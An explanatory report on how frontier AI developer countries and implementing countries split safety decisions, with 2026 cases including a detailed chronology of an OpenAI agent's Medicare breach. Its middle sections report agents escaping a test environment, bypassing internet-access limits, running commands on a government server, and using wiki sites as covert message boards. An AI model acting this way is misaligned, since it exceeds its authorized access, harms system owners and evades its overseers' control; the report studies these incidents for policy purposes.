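# Countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use it: who decides on safety, and what that does to international cooperation

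## Which countries develop frontier AI, and what the others do with it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. People in almost every country use them, and the risks spread with that use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the gravest risks: models that help people build weapons of mass destruction, can attack computer systems, or resist attempts to correct them or switch them off.

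A company settles much of this during training, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit enormous quantities of data. Every product later built on the model inherits the result. A government outside the two countries therefore deals with a finished model, made by what Schwab and colleagues call "companies it cannot license or tax". How much say such governments have over safety, and how much they should have, is now a standing dispute in international AI policy. The dispute starts from an imprecise division between countries that develop AI and countries that use it.

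### The terms

A developer state hosts companies that train frontier models, which at present means the United States and China. An implementing country uses, adapts or regulates frontier models but hosts no company that trains them. Implementing countries include rich ones such as Germany. "Developing country" has its usual economic meaning of a low- or middle-income country, whether or not it develops AI.

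Where the frontier begins depends partly on whether one compares models with the best of their day, a standard that changes every few months, or sets a fixed amount of computation. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets a fixed amount, defining a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model on which others build) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A fixed number is convenient for lawyers, but it becomes outdated as the technology advances, and it makes a developer that gets more out of less computing seem further from the frontier than its models really are.

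An AI middle power is an implementing country or bloc whose market, industry or regional influence gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Other writers define the group differently. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues reject economic advancement as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

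An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it their questions over the internet.

### Who trains the models

The usual measure of AI development is the number of "notable" models a country produces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, counts 50 such models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. It uses a list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, as it stood on February 12, 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding models retroactively, so the totals rise over time. Later figures for 2025 from South Korea's science ministry, included in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), are 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea.

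Some notable models are not frontier models. Epoch AI includes models that advanced the state of the art, but also models that are historically significant or highly cited. South Korea has eight models on the list, which Brookings calls striking for a country with its resources, but Brookings still judges that Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones. Stanford HAI also credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a single model can count for two countries. The list therefore overstates how close countries outside the top two are to the frontier, and even so, they have very few models on it.

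Counting by country also obscures how few organizations develop these models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11) produced more than two-fifths of the total.

### Who has the computing power

Training and running large models takes hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18 percent or so. Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025.

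These shares, published in October 2026, are based on customs records and measure where chips are located, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This is similar to the American share by location, but a chip that Microsoft owns and operates in Europe counts only toward the ownership figure. Epoch AI also notes that most frontier developers run their models on chips owned by others. Much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading laboratories.

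The Chinese figure warrants the most caution. Federal Reserve (2026) staff used an earlier data set of verified computing clusters and treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little about Chinese infrastructure is public. Epoch AI estimates that traders had smuggled the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for AI computing) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records are an unreliable source on smuggling, but mismatches between them can point to it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which US export controls generally permit and which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate. China therefore probably commands more computing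 power than its tenth of the chips suggests, though even double that share would leave it far behind.

### Who uses AI, and who understands it

None of the five countries with the highest rates of generative AI use hosts a frontier developer. Microsoft publishes the widest comparison. In its figures for the second quarter of 2026, as carried in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, the United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 73.3 percent of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI. Singapore follows with 64.3 percent, then Ireland, France and Norway with just under 50 percent each. The United States, where most of these products come from, ranks 21st with 33 percent.

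Poverty holds adoption back because poor countries lack what people need to use AI. Worldwide, 18.8 percent of working-age people used generative AI in that quarter. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), using Microsoft's categories, puts the share at 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. The gap has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) points to electricity, internet access and digital skills, and reports that 90 percent of people in the North have internet access, against 66 percent in the South.

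Countries that mainly use AI also depend on the countries that build it for how well it works in their languages. AI adoption in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than its earlier models.

Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. It derives the numbers from anonymized data that its own products collect, and adjusts them for device market share, internet access and population. These modeled estimates are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). They also don't measure depth of use. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends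 Report 2025* finds that developing countries are further behind on depth of use than a count of users would suggest.

The gap in expertise is less lopsided than the others. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. China leads in publications, citations and patent grants. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person.

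Switzerland's papers and patents do not show that it could train a frontier model if it found the money, because they record what researchers publish, and companies increasingly do not publish how they train their best systems. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or the size of their training data for several of their largest models. Some of the most important expertise at the frontier is practical knowledge inside a handful of firms, which national rankings of researchers do not capture.

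### Why development concentrates

Training a leading model means processing tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), sometimes for more than 100 days without a break. Training costs the same however many people then use the model, and serving an additional user costs very little by comparison. A company with a large market can therefore spread the cost of training over more users. The World Bank argues that this favors countries with a vast, unified domestic market, where firms can also test products on millions of users without having to deal with different languages and regulators.

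One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model has to compete with the world's richest companies to buy from this limited supply. Brookings expects capital spending by the five large American cloud and platform companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. By comparison, in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers for which the EU and national governments offer up to 10 billion euros and hope to attract at least 20 billion more from private investors. The comparison is rough because not all of the American money goes to AI equipment, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

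Skilled people gather where there is computing power and high pay. A good model also brings in customers, whose payments attract investors, and the revenue and investment together fund a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have used their revenue and funding to expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two American companies do.

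Private investment figures follow a similar pattern, but they omit government money. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone received $218 billion, The Next Web (2026) reports. Much of China's AI money comes through government guidance funds, which are state-backed vehicles that invest in favored industries. Quartz reports Stanford's own warning that the private figure significantly understates what China spends. The true ratio is therefore smaller than 23 to 1, but it can't be calculated from private investment alone.

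China is also the main difficulty for the view that money decides everything. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on the comparison that Stanford HAI uses, and the lead had changed hands more than once over the previous year. On that evidence, a country with a seventh of America's chips can stay close. France or Brazil could not necessarily do the same, because China has an enormous domestic market, state funding on a scale nobody has fully counted, its own chip industry and several companies already in the race. The chip industry is weak, though, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's example shows that a country can reach the frontier while spending less than the United States, but it gives little indication of how much less would be enough.

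### What open-weight models change

A country that cannot train a frontier model can still download a good one. Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through paid access on their own servers. The next most common form of release was open weights without restrictions, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Other open-weight models have licenses that forbid commercial use or set other conditions.

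Brookings describes the best Chinese open-weight models as near-frontier and available at very low cost. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. The present lag of open-weight models is harder to measure, because the 2.7 percent gap of March 2026 is between the best American and Chinese models, whether open or closed. The best Chinese model may have been closed, so the best open-weight model probably trailed by at least that much, unless it came from outside China. A small gap in the overall score, which is an average, can also hide a much wider gap in a particular skill, and some skills, such as breaking into computer networks, matter far more for safety than others.

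The size of the lag has practical consequences for implementing countries. Nobody can take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded, and local engineers can adapt it to a language or legal system that the developer neglected. The World Bank recommends such adaptation to countries of middling readiness. Brookings infers that cheap models of this quality weaken the commercial case for a middle power to spend heavily on building its own. A government that relies on them saves a lot of money but has no say over the next model, because the developer decides what goes into it and whether to release its weights at all.

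Running a downloaded model also takes chips. The countries least ready for AI mostly rely on cloud services and data centers abroad, so they can have a model's weights and still depend on others to run it.

### Borderline cases

France is the obvious candidate for a third frontier country. The Paris company Mistral trains and releases general-purpose models and is directly subject to French law. Schwab and colleagues class France as hosting no frontier developer because, on estimates current at the end of July 2026, Mistral had not trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. They treat Canada, home of the developer Cohere, the same way. Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, which limits its independence. The classification is reasonable but fragile, because one larger training run could put France over the threshold without giving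 it any more influence over OpenAI or Alibaba.

The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier laboratories, has its headquarters in London but an American parent. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google when it ranks organizations, and it credits the United Kingdom with only one notable model for 2025. Schwab and colleagues classify countries by where developers have their headquarters, and they include the United Kingdom among their twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. That is consistent only if DeepMind counts as part of Google rather than as a separate company. This seems the better reading when the question is who makes the final decisions about a model, because a parent company can overrule its subsidiary. Still, some of the people who build frontier models live and work under British law, which is true of hardly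 any other implementing country.

The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest AI adoption rate and is also becoming a site for very large data centers. One of them, part of the Stargate project, was under construction in Abu Dhabi when Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) was published. Hosting data centers does not make a country a developer, because whoever owns or rents the chips chooses what to train on them. The UAE is therefore still an implementing country under the definitions above, though it has more to bargain with than most.

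Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely depending on how it is measured. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey in which 97.5 percent of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption* (iAfrica) reports Microsoft's estimate for Kenya, which is 8.7 percent of the working-age population. The survey covers only people who are online, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. If both figures were exactly right, fewer than one in ten working-age Kenyans would be online, whereas the average for the Global South is about two in three. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the sort of people who answer such surveys and from use that Microsoft's data don't capture well. The World Bank ranks Kenya low on AI resources, both in total and per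 person, yet Kenya is drafting rules for AI providers that are stricter than those of much richer countries.

The World Bank sorts countries by whether they can realistically adopt ready-made AI, adapt it to local needs, or innovate. A single country can do all three at once. South Korea builds notable models, while millions of its people use ChatGPT. Japan's Noetra project is developing models for robots and factories, but its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips leaves it exposed to American export law. The United States is mainly a developer, but it still has much to do to put AI to use, since two-thirds of its working-age population did not use generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

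## Who makes the safety decisions about a frontier model

The company that trains a frontier model makes most of the decisions about its safety, many of them before anyone outside has seen the model. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that a small number of private companies determine what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. He writes that states also have strong powers, but over markets, infrastructure, key supplies and the firms themselves. How many of these powers a government can use on a particular model depends largely on whether the developer is based in its country.

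Chatham House finds that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development, but it excludes China's laboratories, which it describes as state-directed. In China it is harder to separate a company from its home government, though a foreign government is still part of neither.

### From the training run to the pause

A company first commits chips, money and staff to a training run. Around the same time, it sets its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which it will add safeguards, give notice or stop. A threshold might be the point at which a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The company usually writes the threshold, tests whether the model has crossed it, and decides how to respond.

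Employees then use the model internally, often for weeks or months before the public can. They may run it as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for instance by searching websites and writing and running code. Outsiders know least about this stage. After release, the developer monitors the model, handles incidents and sometimes pauses it.

| Decision | The company | Its home government | A foreign government |
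|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Chooses the size, timing and purpose | Can restrict chips or require a permit | Can do little unless the run uses computers on its territory |
| Setting capability thresholds | Writes and revises them | Can put thresholds into law or require publication | Can make thresholds a condition of sale |
| Testing | Runs tests and invites outside testers | Can compel access by law | Can test by agreement or as a condition of sale |
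| Internal use | Decides who uses the model and with what safeguards | Can inspect and restrict use | Can rarely act before the model affects systems on its territory |
| Release | Chooses the date, the markets and whether to publish the weights | Can stop a release everywhere | Can keep a product out of its own market |
| Monitoring | Keeps the records of what a closed model does | Can order the company to hand over records | Can watch its own systems and ask for the company's records |
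| Reporting an incident | Decides whom to tell where no law applies | Can set a deadline and penalties | Can set a deadline for companies that do business there |
| Pausing | Can stop training or use at any time | Can order a halt | Can suspend use at home and ask for a wider halt |

Most of the powers listed for the home government are ones it could take by passing a law, and the United States has left many of them unused. Chatham House says the current administration prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. Regulators also lack the computers and technical staff to check a frontier model themselves, so they depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

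A developer's home government can do things that no other government can. In June 2026 the United States halted the release of an Anthropic model. The following week, at a closed meeting in Ottawa, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The meeting's rules prevented BetaKit from naming the adviser, and this is only one person's opinion, but Canadian law does not appear to give the prime minister a way to enforce such a pause.

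### Why the law brings foreign governments in late

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state has wide freedom to make rules about what people do abroad, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Australia's parliament could therefore pass a law about training runs in California, but Australian inspectors could not enter an office in San Francisco and take the records without US permission.

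In practice, a government can enforce its rules on a company that operates or wants to sell in its territory. Companies usually train their models elsewhere and start selling them near the end of the process. By the time a foreign regulator can keep a model out of its market, the company has already built and used it. Keeping the model out also doesn't protect the country from what people do with it from abroad. The European Union's AI Act uses market access to impose duties that cover development, but this works only on companies that want to sell in Europe.

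States can also act against conduct that starts abroad but does damage at home. For example, someone in another country who breaks into an Australian government server can commit an offence under Australian law. This matters for AI agents because a model with an internet connection can reach computers in a foreign country long before its developer offers it for sale there. The model can therefore affect a country that has had no chance to approve or refuse it.

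Some Australian officials want to gain influence over AI companies by having them train models in Australia. *'Matter of urgency'*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that Cameron Gifford, of the prime minister's department, told a parliamentary inquiry that the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train there. It also reports that Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, suggested that Australia could require such companies to give the government early access to new models. Australia's copyright law currently keeps the mostly American companies from training there, in effect, as Reuters explains in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training*.

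The idea is legally sound, because a training run in Queensland would be subject to Australian law in a way that one in Texas isn't. But a company could train one model in Queensland and the next in Texas, and Australia would gain influence only over the first.

### Decisions that companies and Washington made in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets out which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend the change, since a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge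 was voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it without any foreign government's consent.

OpenAI's decisions followed a serious failure in July, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well becomes more likely.

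In September OpenAI paused work again, this time stopping all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent in a training run that got around limits on its internet access on September 20 (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

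Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Medicare breach shortly before the September pause. The complaint may have added to the pressure, but it appears in neither explanation of the pause. Australia had no power to order a pause.

On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. No foreign government signed it. The accord may well improve safety for people in other countries, but if it doesn't, they would have to raise the problem with the US government or the companies.

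### The Medicare breach, day by day

An OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. The site provides statistics to researchers. Many accounts date the break-in to June 18 because it was still that day in California. The fullest chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23.

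OpenAI had given the agent a question about medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved to the Medicare site. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The model was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

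Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because it went back through billions of evaluation and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but the company took another four weeks to tell Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In early September Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that Altman had not yet known about it, although other people in the company had.

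At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address it keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon. They began checking it on Monday, September 14, and by Tuesday had confirmed the vulnerability and rated its impact as low. That evening they told the ASD and took the portal offline. On Wednesday the ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff for more detail.

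Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, asked for an urgent meeting on Thursday, September 17, after her advisers learned of the breach. The next day one of her staff noticed news reports that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve, which raised the question of whether the Medicare breach would be included. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. A briefing to the minister that day stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

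The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on Saturday, September 19, 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the news then spent nine days inside the Australian government before reaching them. Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York.

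He also named three other official websites that OpenAI's models might have visited. Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing on October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. The government's first account of the damage, given two weeks after it received the email, was therefore based on incomplete facts.

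Altman declined to appear at the parliamentary hearing in Sydney and sent Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That concession was the most important part of the hearing, because when only the company can detect an incident, its decision whether to report it also determines whether a government can investigate.

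### What OpenAI owed Australia, and what Australia could do

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the authorities. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* adds that the United States has no general requirement for companies to report dangerous AI behavior when they discover it, though members of Congress have introduced a bill. Australia requires larger businesses and operators of critical infrastructure to report a ransom payment within 72 hours (Protiviti, 2026), but that duty falls only on victims who pay, and nobody had demanded a ransom from Medicare.

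When AI developers have no duty to notify governments of incidents, governments have to learn of them in other ways. Bradshaw told the inquiry that the ASD was learning of AI agents' escapes and abnormal behavior "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". In one case that emerged through the media, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German site earlier in the year. OpenAI then acknowledged in September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026) reports the company's statement that such incidents needed more transparency.

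Australia was able to take its own website offline, investigate and complain, but prosecution was harder. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, lawyer Blaine Hattie points to the federal offence of unauthorized access to restricted data, without saying that OpenAI had committed it. Because an AI agent is not a legal person and can't have intent or knowledge in law, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the necessary intent or knowledge. Hattie expects that to be very difficult where an agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen. In the same article, Toby Walsh, a prominent Australian AI researcher, argues for prosecuting OpenAI because, he says, it could easily have prevented the breach.

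Government sources thought early on that OpenAI had probably not broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays Australia's ABC. No court has tested that view. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics compiles its stories from other outlets, so this account needs some caution. If it is right, the difficulty of reaching American companies doesn't fully explain the lack of an investigation, because the victim was an Australian government agency that could presumably have made the report itself.

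In October, an Australian parliamentary committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese with early recommendations, ahead of a final report due at the end of November. It called for independent safety audits of leading AI companies, with expert access to their systems, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. It also recommended that companies training frontier models in Australia be required to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* summarizes the letter.

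On November 10 Albanese accepted the 18 recommendations of the government's own rapid review and announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* presents mandatory reporting as settled policy, with a bill to follow in 2027, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within set time limits. The review also proposed exploring legal protection for companies that report promptly, so that fear of punishment does not keep them silent.

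A possible new offence would address Hattie's difficulty. It would apply when a model does damage and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" against it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A prosecutor could then focus on the company's precautions without having to prove that it intended the break-in. Much would depend on what a court thought reasonable for a technology that its own makers do not fully control.

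The government is also considering duties to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, allow independent evaluation, and notify Australia rapidly of incidents. On paper, the first duty would cover a model still inside a California laboratory. To enforce it, Australia would need the company's cooperation, help from American authorities, or something in Australia that the company values. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and Reuters, notes that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. The government has also not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether its remedies fit what went wrong.

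### Does regulation at home protect everyone else?

Foreign governments may not need their own power over development. If the United States made its companies build safe models, Australians would benefit as much as Americans. One competent regulator close to the developer might also do better than dozens far away. Safeguards that a company trains into a model usually stay in place in every market, and a pause or a cancelled release protects everyone for as long as it lasts.

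The Medicare case gives this argument some support. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. He said this had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An American law requiring such monitoring would have protected the Australian portal better than anything Australia could do afterwards.

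But regulation in a developer's home country often covers only part of what worries foreigners. Rules that apply when a company releases a model would not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI had not released it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude systems that companies develop but do not offer to that public. A Chinese company that offers a model only to foreigners does not have to meet these rules.

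Safety information reaches other countries less reliably than safeguards do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so Australian officials can read them. But developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics website would probably not count. Even if it did, Australia would depend on California to pass on the warning.

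Foreigners and their governments also have no say in whether the protection continues. Trump has tried to stop individual American states from regulating AI. If he succeeded against California, people abroad who had benefited from its law would lose that protection too. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to bind its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

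## Who may use a frontier model, and who can cut access

Governments with little say over how a company builds a frontier model also have little say over whether their people may use it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to its most capable model. In June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners from its next two models. Both decisions had safety reasons, but they also left people outside the United States without a tool they could have used to protect themselves.

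### Three kinds of restriction

A company that thinks general release of a model would be dangerous may stage the release, starting with a few users it trusts and admitting more as its safeguards improve. An export control is an order from the company's home government, which the company must obey even if it considers the model safe. Commercial limits, which are unrelated to danger, include price and the rationing that results when a company has too few chips to serve everyone.

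A government without access needs to know which restriction it faces, because the remedies differ. It can argue with the company about a staged release or pay a high price, but an export control requires it to persuade the US or Chinese government.

In practice the restrictions overlap. Anthropic priced its April model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*, so even an organization chosen for access needed money, though the company set aside up to $100 million in credits. When one of the later models returned after the June order, many subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had predicted in May that access would soon be "scarce and selective". A company short of chips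 has to choose among its customers anyway, and it may find it easiest to choose the ones its home government favors.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model, to look for weaknesses in their software. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and an attacker could use the same ability to break into systems.

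Eleven outside organizations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access.

Singapore's government had no direct access to the model, although only the United Arab Emirates has a higher rate of generative AI use. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that the government was working with partners that had the model and that he knew of no local bank with access, according to Tech Wire Asia. *Operators of critical services in Spore must urgently raise defences*, a May report in Singapore Law Watch, confirms that government agencies had no direct access. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, added that the agencies worked closely with the engineering teams that many frontier companies have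 in the country.

Keeping Mythos Preview out of Singapore lowered the risk that someone there would misuse or leak it, but it also stopped Singapore's defenders from using it on their own systems. That loss was partly offset because Singapore runs on much the same browsers and operating systems as other countries and gets the fixes when Microsoft or Google releases them. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But those partners had little reason to examine software written for a Singaporean hospital or port.

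Anthropic's way of choosing partners also worked against small countries. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Singapore has about six million people, so even a failure of its whole power grid would affect far fewer than that. A company with few places to give has good reason to protect as many people as possible with each one, but a minister who answers to six million people would see it differently.

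Early access was valuable because it gave defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally strong models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Organizations without early access would start their repairs only when attackers got the same ability. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such tools.

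### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off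 for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government restored access in steps, starting with US organizations. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for a set of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to foreign Glasswing partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* likewise describes Mythos 5 as limited to selected US organizations. On July 1 Anthropic added a note that access to both models had returned, but the note did not mention the foreign partners.

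The administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though it is unclear how formally. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says at one point that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access and at another that it barred the public release. The government later removed this restriction too. Informal pressure and a legal ban have the same effect on a foreign customer, but a ban leaves an order that a court or legislature can examine.

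### Deemed exports

US law treats some transfers of technology inside the country as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, this counts as a "deemed export" to the person's home country, and the company may need a license. The reasoning is that people take what they have learned home with them. US permanent residents are normally exempt.

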